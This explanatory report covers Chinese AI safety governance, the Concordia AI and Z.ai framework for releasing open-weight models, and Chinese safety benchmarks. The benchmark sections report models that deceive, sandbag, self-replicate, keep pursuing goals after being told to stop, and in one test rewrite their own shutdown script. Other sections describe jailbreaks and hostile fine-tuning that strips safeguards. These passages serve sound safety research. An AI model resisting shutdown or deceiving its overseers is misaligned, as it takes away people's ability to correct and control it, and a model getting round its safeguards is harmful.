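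Five of the 14 steering committee members listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) work at Chinese institutions: Tse, Xue, Yao, Zhang and Zhou. They took part as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers. It is more practical than most conference statements because it identifies technical problems for researchers to work on. Its evidence on filtering training data, described earlier in connection with tampering, applies directly to open-weight models. Some of its ten principles, including runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight, are harder to apply because a developer cannot enforce them on downloaded copies.

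The same people and organizations keep appearing at these meetings. Yao took part in the Shanghai and London dialogues and sits on the Singapore committee. Safe AI Forum co-hosted the London dialogue and helped run the Singapore workshop. This continuity probably explains how the texts became more specific so quickly. It also means that agreement among the signatories is weak evidence of wider agreement in China or elsewhere, since most of them were already worried about severe risks when they arrived.

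### Open weights on the programme in 2026

By WAIC 2026, which Xi Jinping opened, open weights had become a separate topic at the safety forums. Concordia AI had focused its 2024 forum on safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation. In 2026 it hosted the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, and its published takeaways cover open weights, global governance and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. The speakers included Bengio, Zhou, Xue, the American social scientist Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy.

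Zhou's presentation at WAIC 2026 was mostly about how to test models. Paul Triolo, a contributor to the Asia Society collection by Graylin and colleagues, heard him describe a single process that would examine a model's abilities, safety, use of software tools and behaviour as an agent, and would continue throughout the model's life. For open-weight models, later findings can help defenders prepare and inform the next release, but they cannot repair existing copies.

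The clearest product of Concordia AI's forum was a summary of speeches, though the organisation also used the conference to launch a new version of its testing platform. Other gatherings that week also consisted mainly of talk. More than 300 people attended a forum on 18 July called "From Consensus to Action", according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). Tse told Sixth Tone that he had noticed more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection, which matches the shift in the London statement. The conference chair also issued a non-binding statement giving the host's account of the meeting. It highlighted open-source development alongside data security and risk, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

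Alvin Wang Graylin found that several people he met at the conference volunteered support for an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. At a session on cooperation over very advanced AI, he heard a case for more modest arrangements that countries could adopt without trusting each other or having similar laws. They could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how to report one and which tests to recognise. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to try to avoid dangerous encounters. A common way to report incidents, still only a proposal when the conference ended, would be particularly useful for open models, whose developers cannot see how people use them.

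### Who stayed away

Triolo regretted the lack of American participation at WAIC 2025, according to a press summary in Briefly's *Inside the Summit Where China Pitched Its AI Agenda to the World*. He presumably meant official participation, since Russell took part in a panel there and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt proposed red lines and exchanges of personnel. As private citizens, they could not commit the United States to such proposals. Members of an American delegation attended CnAISDA's closed-door evening in 2026. Even then, the Chinese contacts Graylin met doubted that Washington would honour an agreement, and several said AI diplomacy lacked a figure like Henry Kissinger, who had standing on both sides.

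For open weights, the more serious gap in participation is among Chinese developers, who decide what to publish. Concordia AI's partial list of Shanghai Consensus signatories includes one founder of a Chinese model company, Zhu Yibo of StepFun, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. The steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading American developers, but nobody from a Chinese company.

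Developers may be more willing to speak at private meetings. At WAIC 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua centres and two Oxford groups held a workshop on warning of AI crises and coordinating the response. People from industry attended, under rules that let participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. These rules make it easier to discuss a company's weaknesses frankly, but they also make it almost impossible for outsiders to tell whether anyone changed their mind or made a promise.

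### From two workshops to a framework

A Chinese developer took part in the drafting for Concordia AI's 2026 work on open weights. Concordia AI held an Open-weight AI Risk Management Workshop in Paris at the 2026 meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. At WAIC in July, it held an Open-weight AI Governance Workshop with FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit.

FAR.AI had already brought together more than 150 technical researchers and policymakers at its June 2025 conference in Washington, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (FAR.AI, 2025). The two organisations had also worked together on an AI safety meetup in Singapore in November 2025.

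Four months after the Shanghai workshop, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Tse and colleagues list five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai, and thank the participants in both workshops for their advice. Six other people gave feedback, including Stephen Casper, whose paper on the technical problems of open-weight models came up earlier in the discussion of tampering, and two Concordia AI staff members, Kwan Yee Ng and Gabriel Wagner.

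The workshops' effect on the framework is harder to tell, because Tse and colleagues do not trace any passage to either meeting. Much of the framework's structure, including its six stages and its red and yellow lines, follows version 2.0 of the general framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, the successor to the one that Zhou announced at WAIC 2025. Many steps in the general framework depend on a developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. For the open-weight version, Tse and colleagues identified these steps at each stage and adapted them. Workshop participants could have helped with any of this, but the inherited structure suggests that the meetings mostly refined an existing plan.

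The WAIC 2025 action plan called for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities but did not assign anyone to write them. The project also did some of this work, and Tse and colleagues describe their framework in nearly the same words as the plan. They connect it to the recommendations of the UN scientific panel rather than to the plan, so the similarity may be a coincidence. A small independent organisation and a company wrote the guidelines before any government body publicly took on the task.

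Unlike the scientists' statements, this framework was co-written by a company that publishes the weights of powerful models, Z.ai. Its staff could say which safeguards a developer can realistically apply before release, but they also had a reason to prefer rules acceptable to Z.ai. The workshop participants in Paris and Shanghai gave advice but did not sign the framework, so it has the backing of Concordia AI and Z.ai, not of every participant.

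## How does the Chinese framework for open-weight models decide what may be released?

Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. Developers who follow it place a model in one of three zones before they release its weights. They may release a green model in full, but a yellow model only in stages or to restricted groups of users. They must reduce the risk of a red model and assess it again before they can release it. The zone depends on what the model could do after someone has tampered with it, who could use it and where, and how well society could cope with the harm. The framework sets no numerical thresholds for these factors, so two careful developers could place the same model in different zones.

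The framework covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models, because Tse and colleagues do not want to burden the many weaker ones. They call it the first comprehensive, evidence-based foundation for release decisions. *Beyond the Binary* had already proposed in February 2026 that developers open their models in tiers, based on demonstrated safety and context, so the claim to be first depends on the word "comprehensive".

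### The parent framework and its lines

The open-weight framework builds on a general one written by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. They released version 1.0 of the general framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026, as a guide for developers of any general-purpose model, open or closed. Version 1.0 covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and manipulation. According to Concordia AI, it also covered dangers that can arise without a malicious user, such as deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human supervision.

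Version 1.0 ties each yellow line, or early warning, to a concrete scenario that could lead to a red line, or unacceptable outcome. The laboratory identified these scenarios by considering where someone might use the model, who might misuse it, and which abilities the model would need. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* applies this method to cyberattacks. The setting might be a criminal's anonymous servers, a large network of hijacked computers, or a state's offline machines with a private stock of software flaws that are not publicly known. The attacker might be someone seeking to launch cheap attacks on a large scale or an expert trying to break into one well-defended target. The model would need security knowledge as well as general skill in coding, reasoning and using tools.

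The laboratory then built tests around such scenarios. In one scenario, an attacker with some knowledge uses an AI agent to exploit known flaws. To test this, the laboratory gave an agent an isolated computer with hacking tools and internet access, and asked it to find a hidden string of text on target systems. The score is informative about that kind of attacker, but much less so about a state that can exploit secret flaws.

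Version 1.0 already had the three zones. Developers could deploy green models routinely and yellow ones under stronger controls, but had to suspend the development or deployment of red ones. In 2025, the laboratory tested 18 models and placed none in the red zone.

Version 2.0 sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The developer of a yellow model manages it by checking users' identities, restricting what they can send and receive through an API, and overseeing where they deploy the model. A developer who publishes the weights can no longer use any of these measures, and Tse and colleagues say this is where their framework differs most from the parent framework. They kept the parent's six stages, which are risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety research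 site, lists the same stages.

### Identifying the risks that openness changes

In the first stage, developers identify how publishing the weights would change the risks in version 2.0. Tse and colleagues divide these risks into misuse and accidents. Under misuse, they first list tampering and the developer's inability to monitor use.

They add that nobody can enforce the labelling of AI-generated content. An API operator can put a hidden watermark in everything its model writes, but someone running a private copy can leave it out or train the model to stop producing it. This makes a large manipulation campaign cheaper to run and harder to trace.

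Tse and colleagues also expect the danger from frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because the largest models need expensive hardware and skilled staff. This fits poorly with their later explanation that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and repost it for ordinary users to download and run. Hardware limits who can run the biggest models at home, but it is a much weaker limit on a criminal who rents computing power or pays to use a copy that somebody else hosts.

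Accidents involve no ill intent. A company might fine-tune a model on customer-service data and weaken its safety training without noticing, or a flaw in a popular model might cause the same failure in hundreds of products built on it.

### Four factors and one rule

In the second stage, developers set a limit on acceptable risk. They start from the red and yellow lines of version 2.0, then use four factors to judge how wide a safety margin an open model needs. The first three come from the analysis in version 1.0.

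| Factor | What developers consider | What changes when they publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where people run the model, under which rules and with what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, and nobody has a full view of its uses |
| Threat source (T) | The people, faults or accidents that could set off harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once, and fine-tuning adds unpredictable behaviour |
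| Enabling capability (C) | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | What counts is the most a skilled attacker could get out of the weights |
| Societal resilience (R) | How well a society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders get the weights too and can build their own protections |

A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. The factors have no units or set weights, and Tse and colleagues want developers to judge them together rather than run a separate pass-or-fail test on each.

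The rule explains why an open model reaches a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Suppose a company offers the same model through an API and as a download, and either copy could help a criminal with hacking. The company can back up the API copy's refusals with guardrails and account bans, or withdraw it altogether, but it loses that control over copies people have downloaded.

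Users can remove the refusals from a downloadable model, and the company cannot restrict who gets a public download as it can restrict who uses an API. Four groups therefore have access. Ordinary users rely on bypass tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune the model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build attack tools around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

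Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a lower threshold for open models when capability is measured "as released". If a developer has instead measured capability after tampering with the model, the estimate of C already includes the loss of the safeguards, and lowering the threshold for the same reason would count that loss twice. Some extra margin still makes sense, because more people can access an open model and the testers may have missed the best attack.

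The difference between open and closed models is also less clear in practice, because attackers have bypassed the protections of closed models too, including through fine-tuning services. Tse and colleagues think developers might be able to raise the thresholds for open models over time if the open-source community becomes good at spotting threats.

Resilience is the hardest factor to judge. It includes public education about false information, stronger computer networks, and checks by companies that make DNA to order, which could stop a customer from ordering part of a dangerous virus. Because these defences change, a model might be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable two years later. Tse and colleagues add that the answer depends on the "receiving society", but a developer cannot choose which society receives a public download. If hospitals in one country repair their software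 within days and those in another take months, a careful developer would have to plan for the slower country, which makes the threshold much stricter than the phrase suggests.

Open release can raise resilience as well as test it if defenders adapt faster than attackers. Papadatos, of the French nonprofit SaferAI, doubts that they do. He said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued in the same article that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Whether defenders adapt faster probably depends on the field, since a software company can send out a fix overnight but a vaccine takes much longer.

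### Testing the worst case

The third stage, analysis, begins before training. Developers estimate the "safety gap", the difference between the dangerous things a model will do with its safeguards intact and what it can do without them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap grows as models get larger, so a company planning a bigger open model should expect a wider gap than in its last one.

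Before release, developers run a worst-case analysis by attacking the model themselves. They fine-tune it on harmful material, edit its weights or alter its internal activity while it runs, and then measure how much it helps with, for example, a cyberattack. They also need to consider less obvious changes, such as compressing the model, merging it with another or training a new model on its answers. Outside auditors need the weights to do this, since an API would let them test little beyond prompts. Tse and colleagues consider tests under hostile fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release within the framework's scope.

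They write that simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could extract. Tampering usually brings out more than clever prompts do, but "upper bound" is a slight overstatement, because someone with a better method might get more from the same weights a year later.

### Working out what a release adds

Developers also analyse marginal risk, by comparing the model with existing tools and with other open and closed models. The result determines how much scrutiny the model needs:

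- If it exceeds the best closed models, it needs the most intensive tests, an audit by a third party and continuous monitoring after release.
- If it matches them, it needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
- If it is well below them, simplified tests and self-governance by industry and the community are enough.

The choice of baseline can change the answer. An attacker has to get past a closed model's guardrails, so they may get far less help than the model is capable of giving. An open model somewhat weaker than its closed rivals could therefore still be the most useful hacking assistant a criminal can get. A fair comparison would measure the help a tampered open model gives against the help outsiders can extract from a closed one. Tse and colleagues do not spell out this comparison.

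Comparisons with competitors also give developers an incentive to lower their standards together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind a lower score on risk tolerance because version 3.0 of its safety framework allows such comparisons to justify deployment. Tse and colleagues partly recognise the problem. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold should move, but they do not set a schedule for the review or say who should take part.

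Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tool access or form of release, because the earlier results are then out of date. Once the weights are public, developers have to rely on indirect signs of misuse, such as abuse of similar models offered through APIs, altered copies on public sites, and incident reports from other organisations.

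### Green, yellow and red

In the fourth stage, evaluation, developers turn the analysis into a decision.

- **Green zone.** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the model and for altered versions of it, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. The developer may publish the weights, with documentation and a way to receive reports of harm.
- **Yellow zone.** The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host the model add safeguards. The developer releases it in stages, limits it to vetted researchers or approved uses, or offers it through an API while deciding about the weights.
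- **Red zone.** The model has crossed a red line in at least one field. The developer suspends or postpones release and evaluates it again.

To qualify for the green zone, a model must behave well in the version its developer uploads, and the worst versions that could plausibly be derived from it must also be acceptable.

The yellow zone differs most from the parent framework. A company whose closed model falls in the yellow zone can sell access to the public and watch for abuse. The developer of an open model can do this only until it publishes the weights, so its main choice is which form of access to offer and when. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which went to vetted security partners before its weights became public.

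Whether the weights can then be released depends largely on how well the safeguards survive further training. Tse and colleagues are pessimistic about this, noting that an attacker can even get the model to write the harmful examples needed to undo its own safety training. The usual tests can also make safeguards look more durable than they are. They conclude that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for an open model than for one behind an API, and that developers should report this uncertainty and account for it in later decisions.

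A staged release helps only if something improves between the stages. Security teams might use the time to fix the flaws the model can exploit, which raises R, or the developer might retrain the model, which lowers C. If neither happens, the last stage is as dangerous as immediate release would have been. Tse and colleagues do not specify what has to change before a yellow model's weights can be released.

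If new evidence puts a model in the red zone after its weights are public, the developer can no longer suspend the release. Hosting sites can still remove copies, and defenders can prepare for attacks.

### Why filtering the training data comes first

For the fifth stage, mitigation, Tse and colleagues rate filtering training data among the most durable defences available. Safety training teaches a model to decline a request, but the knowledge needed to answer stays in the weights, where an attacker can try to reach it. If the developer removes the relevant texts before training, there is much less for the attacker to recover. The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues described earlier supports this, and the studies Tse and colleagues cite found that filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

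Methods that developers apply later have done worse. "Unlearning" often hides dangerous knowledge without removing it. In one study, researchers broke leading methods by fine-tuning the models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Other researchers are trying to embed safeguards so deeply that removing them would take almost as much work as retraining the model, but nobody has yet done this reliably. Anthropic has experimented with confining selected abilities to a separate part of the model that a developer could leave out of the public version. So far it has shown this only in small models.

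Filtering also has limits. A user can give the model a scientific paper containing the missing information, or connect it to a search engine, and a capable model may use what it reads. Researchers also don't know exactly which texts produce which abilities. An attacker with enough of the missing data can teach the model the subject, although this takes more resources than removing a refusal. For these reasons, Tse and colleagues recommend several layers of defence.

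Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard, but it is also the least useful against cyberattacks. A developer can remove much of virology from the data and still have an excellent coding assistant, but can't do the same with computer security.

Guardrails that a developer ships with the weights prevent some accidents, deter unskilled attackers, and give companies that build on the model a starting point, even though anyone can switch them off. Hidden marks in the weights can help investigators identify the original model behind an altered copy, though a determined attacker can remove them.

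### Responsibility after the download

The sixth stage, governance, divides responsibility among everyone who handles the model. The developer still needs risk committees, internal audits and emergency plans. These don't cover the company that fine-tunes the model, the website that hosts the new version or the hospital that uses it, so Tse and colleagues want each of them to have its own procedures. They point to European Union guidance under which a company that significantly changes a general-purpose model becomes its legal "provider".

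Tse and colleagues give hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope, a central role because these sites can check users' identities and monitor downloads. However, a developer's rules often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy under a new name. They leave open who should be responsible for the harm when someone else modifies a model and misuses it. This matters to a company deciding whether to publish a model, because the answer affects how much of the damage it might have to pay for.

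### An invented model, from training to decision

Suppose a company has trained a model called Lark, which is especially good at programming, and wants to publish its weights. Lark and the figures that follow are invented.

The company removed advanced virology from the training data but kept the material on computer security because programmers need it. Lark normally refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, but only three after a day of hostile fine-tuning. The altered version takes control of 11 of the 20 computers on a practice network. The best open model already available, altered in the same way, takes control of six. A leading closed model takes control of 15 when its own developer tests it without guardrails, but only four when outsiders have to get past the guardrails.

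In biology, the testers fine-tune Lark on virology papers and ask it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It does no better than a student with a search engine. They also let it read the papers while it works, to see whether this makes up for the filtered data, and the result is the same. Lark is in the green zone for biological harm.

Cyberattacks are harder to judge. Anyone could run Lark (E), including criminals who rent computing power (T). The altered version is clearly better at breaking into networks than anything such criminals can get now (C). Hospital network operators think they would need three months to repair the flaws it exploits (R). If the red line is a successful attack on a well-defended hospital without expert help, the altered version never crosses it, so the company puts Lark in the yellow zone for cyberattacks and doesn't publish the weights yet.

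The company gives Lark to vetted security teams, then offers it to the public through an API that monitors accounts. After three months, it runs the tests again, adding any new tampering methods researchers have found. Because of the repairs, the altered version takes control of only five computers and adds little to what the older open model could do. The company moves Lark to the green zone and publishes the weights. If the altered version had still taken control of 11 computers, the company would have kept Lark behind the API. If it had broken into the hospital, the company would have moved Lark to the red zone.

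The framework contains no number that would settle how to read the first set of results, so another team could disagree with the first. It might argue that Lark's 11 computers put it well below the closed model's 15, that simplified tests were therefore enough, and that hospitals should repair their networks anyway, and then ask to publish at once. The first team has the better case, because criminals can't get the closed model's full ability.

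### Thresholds without numbers

Tse and colleagues prefer judgement to fixed figures because the four factors interact and resilience varies with time and place, so the same test score could mean different things in different circumstances. They acknowledge that developers with different tolerance for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. Another drawback of fixed figures is that a score that looks alarming on one year's test may be ordinary on the next year's.

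Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has followed the framework. A company that wants to publish a model can judge society to be resilient, choose a favourable baseline and call the result green. The framework does not require the company to announce, before it sees the results, which score on which test would stop a release. Such a rule would make it harder to arrange a green result, though the company could still revise the score later if it explained why.

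Other safety frameworks share this weakness to some extent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies define their thresholds differently and leave different margins between a warning in a test and the danger itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found that the industry has done too little to define acceptable risk. Vague thresholds matter more for open models because a company that misjudges a closed model can still restrict it. Concordia AI's monitoring platform does produce numerical risk indices, and in August 2026 Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed a "key threshold". Such indices could have given developers at least a default threshold from which to argue for exceptions.

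### The missing risk

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risks to society out of the identification stage for lack of evidence that open release makes either worse. They promise to add both if the evidence changes. This fits a framework that focuses on what openness adds. A model that resists shutdown might do so whether its weights are public or private, and public weights let more researchers look for the cause.

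But if people notice the problem after an open release, nobody can reach every copy to turn it off or retrain it, as a company can with its own closed model. Tse and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution about misuse, and it applies here too. Tampering might also remove whatever training makes a model accept correction. The evidence is thin partly because current models lack the abilities that full loss of control would require, so waiting for proof is risky when a release can't be undone.

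Concordia AI takes loss of control seriously in its other work. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* lists it as one of the four fields that Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. These findings concern models in general and don't show that openness is to blame, but they make the omission more surprising.

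The framework still partly covers loss of control, although its list of risks to identify leaves it out. The rule for the red zone refers to the red lines in version 2.0, which include loss of control. Read literally, the rule would require a developer to suspend the release of a model that crossed that line. Tse and colleagues also want developers to disclose how they monitor a model's hidden reasoning, in case it contains harmful plans that the model's answers don't reveal. A developer who worked only from the list could skip the tests that would reveal either problem.

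### A framework written partly by a developer

Z.ai publishes the weights of powerful models and helped write the rules for publishing them. Companies commonly write their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Z.ai at least shared the work with a safety organisation, and parts of the framework go against its commercial interests, especially the lower thresholds for open models and the requirement to test what a model can do after tampering.

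Other parts suit Z.ai. The framework calls for a third-party audit specifically when an open model outperforms the best closed ones. In October 2026, closed models held the top eight places on a leading comparison of language models (Newsroom America, 2026). A developer whose open models trail the best closed ones by a few months could therefore follow the framework without ever commissioning such an audit. The framework also cites Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Anthropic, a competitor, had called that model a major cyberattack risk a month earlier.

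The framework does not bind Z.ai, because it consists of recommendations and contains no promise by the company to follow them. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, signed international safety commitments that asked companies to publish thresholds for severe risks. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments by October 2025. The framework supplies part of the method for fulfilling them, but Z.ai would still have to publish its own thresholds and show how each new model compares with them.

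## What have Chinese comparisons of many models found?

Developers who follow the framework for open-weight models compare each new model with those already available, which they can only do if somebody has given many models the same tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, have all published such comparisons. Those that cover frontier risks found that the risks were growing or that defences against them were weak. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI were usually among the safest, but one ranking put DeepSeek's open models close to them and ahead of Google's closed ones.

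These results mostly describe models as their developers released them, not after tampering. British and American government institutes have tested Chinese open models in more depth, mainly on hacking, so their findings offer a partial check on the Chinese results.

### Eighteen models in July 2025

The first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025, compares 18 models on seven risks. Thirteen were open: six from Alibaba, four from Meta, two from DeepSeek and one from the French company Mistral. The five closed models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

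| Risk | What the testers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Finding a hidden string on a server; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical harm | Spotting errors in laboratory procedures; answering or refusing questions about hazardous substances | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in yellow |
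| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberately doing badly on a test | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the assigned goal while working towards another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to another machine, with everything it needs to run, without supervision | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
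| Collusion | Several AI agents cooperating to defraud people online | No zone assigned |

All the models in the yellow zone for deception and self-replication were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They included both open models, such as DeepSeek's R1, and closed ones, such as OpenAI's o4-mini. Safety scores for hacking, manipulation and collusion also gradually fell in newer models.

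In the laboratory's measurements of general ability, open models were then furthest behind on tasks that require an assistant to take several steps and use tools. On GAIA, a set of such tasks, o4-mini scored 61% and R1 50%, and none of the other open models reached 34%. R1 and o4-mini tied at 87% on problems from a mathematics competition. A cyberattack that a model carries out on its own also takes many steps, so the weakness on multi-step tasks probably limited the harm open models could do in 2025.

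The open models on the list are standard releases, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-70b-instruct, rather than altered copies. This matters most for the biological and chemical tests, which partly measured whether a model refused hazardous questions. Scores that reward refusals make an open model's release look safer than it is, so the knowledge scores are a better guide.

### What goes into a risk index

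Concordia AI built its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to track models over time, whereas the laboratory's report describes one moment. The platform uses risk indices for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights*, which presents the platform's first results from 2025, found record highs in all four fields. Over the previous year, the highest index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

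These figures track the riskiest model so far, which means they can never fall, and a single release can raise them. They are useful for judging the worst model in circulation, but not the typical one.

Trends also varied between developers. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in every field. The cyberattack risk of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax spiked early and then declined. Since these three Chinese companies publish weights and the leading GPT and Claude models are closed, the results look like evidence that open models are more dangerous.

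But the comparison depends on what the index measures. GPT and Claude models were among the most capable in the world, so an index that rates them as low-risk must give considerable weight to safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Tampering with an open model removes that behaviour. The later decline in the Chinese companies' indices could therefore mean that their official models refused more often, even though an attacker could still get just as much from the weights.

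Guardrails can also change results substantially. In a separate Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A study that tests closed models with their guardrails and open models without them is comparing whole products with models alone.

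In August 2026, after launching version 2.0 of the platform, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as several models crossed a key threshold. This was a much steeper increase than the 17% to 50% rises in the first results. A real increase is plausible, because British testers had seen some of the largest jumps in hacking ability they had ever recorded that spring. But any changes to the tests or scoring in version 2.0 could also account for part of the rise.

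### One ranking for 94 kinds of risk

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published a much broader comparison in February 2026. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. Yi Zeng, the institute's director, co-wrote the paper.

The benchmark has 20 categories, which the researchers divide further into 94 risks:

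- Seven "fundamental" categories cover six kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and invasions of privacy, and the behaviour of AI agents that cheat at a task or resist interruption.
- Five "extended" categories cover robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic or existential risks.
- Eight "industrial" categories cover fields such as healthcare, finance and education.

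The researchers also tried five types of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and measured how often harmful requests got through (the attack success rate).

Claude models did best in the overall ranking, which covers 18 of the 22 models. DeepSeek and GPT models matched them or came close, while Gemini and Llama models were less consistent under attack. Open models didn't consistently rank above or below closed ones, since DeepSeek's open models did better than both the closed Gemini models and the open Llama models.

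Nearly all the models did well on harmful content and in the industrial categories, but they did much worse on agents, science, robots, social behaviour and catastrophic risks. In agent tasks, some pursued a goal despite human commands to stop. In games, some deceived other players without being told to. Models also sometimes revealed restricted knowledge in response to ordinary scientific questions.

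Tong and colleagues think developers have had years to train models against older, well-defined harms but much less time for newer ones. They also think models have learned to avoid forbidden words without recognising harmful intentions. This would explain why jailbreaks disguised as academic questions worked especially well in the tests on scientific ethics.

A single ranking can hide this difference. Harmful content accounts for 30 of the 94 risks, so a model that refuses offensive requests well may rank high even if it is unreliable as an agent. Ranks also don't show how far apart the models are. The separate scores for biology, hacking and self-replication are more useful than a model's overall rank to somebody deciding whether to publish weights.

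Jailbreaks changed the models' ranking considerably. The Llama models seemed robust when the researchers asked for harmful content directly, but jailbreaks raised their failure rates at least severalfold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude. Claude models remained robust, and some attacks lowered their failure rate. This suggests that testing with only direct requests can seriously overestimate the strength of a model's safety training.

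The paper also reports that V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek's V3.2 optimised for long reasoning, was more vulnerable on several measures than the ordinary V3.2. The researchers conclude that pursuing extreme reasoning performance "often inevitably" leaves less room for safety. Two versions of one model are weak evidence for this, because DeepSeek may simply have given Speciale less safety training. The paper's Gemini results are evidence against it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted attacks on fundamental safety much better than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers credit to improvements in its training and filters.

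A jailbreak is also a milder test than tampering, because it changes only the prompt, not the weights. DeepSeek's high ranking therefore applies only to the official models, and the experiments described earlier suggest that their refusals would not survive fine-tuning.

### CAICT's narrower tests

CAICT publishes results more regularly than some other Chinese testers, but its results cover less. Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI checked three important Chinese safety benchmarks and found that only CAICT had followed through with regular updates. CAICT tested 15 models for hallucination and found rates above 10% in all of them, with wide differences between models.

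Another CAICT test covered 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. All were open-source, so the test could not compare open models with closed ones. A coding model may write flawed code that exposes its user to attack, or it may help an attacker write malicious software. Better training can reduce accidental flaws in both open and closed models, but a test of the official version is weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

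CAICT has remarked that Chinese tests stress compliance with law and values, while foreign tests stress frontier risks. In a compliance test, testers check whether an answer breaks a rule, whereas in a frontier-risk test they try to find out whether the model would help somebody cause a disaster. Frontier-risk tests cost more because they need experts, practice networks and long tasks. Chinese developers also don't have to pass one to launch a chatbot.

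The remark fits CAICT's published results and the regulator's question banks, but it fits Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI poorly because both concentrate on frontier risks. The Beijing institute's benchmark includes both questions on harmful content and a section on catastrophic risk. The difference is therefore more between Chinese bodies that serve regulators or industry and those that study severe harm than between China and the rest of the world.

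### How far behind are the open models?

The American institute, CAISI, and the British AI Security Institute often estimate how far a new open model lags behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well. Defenders can use this lag to estimate how long they have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available without safeguards.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

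p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The method can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests, just as examiners can compare students who sat overlapping papers.

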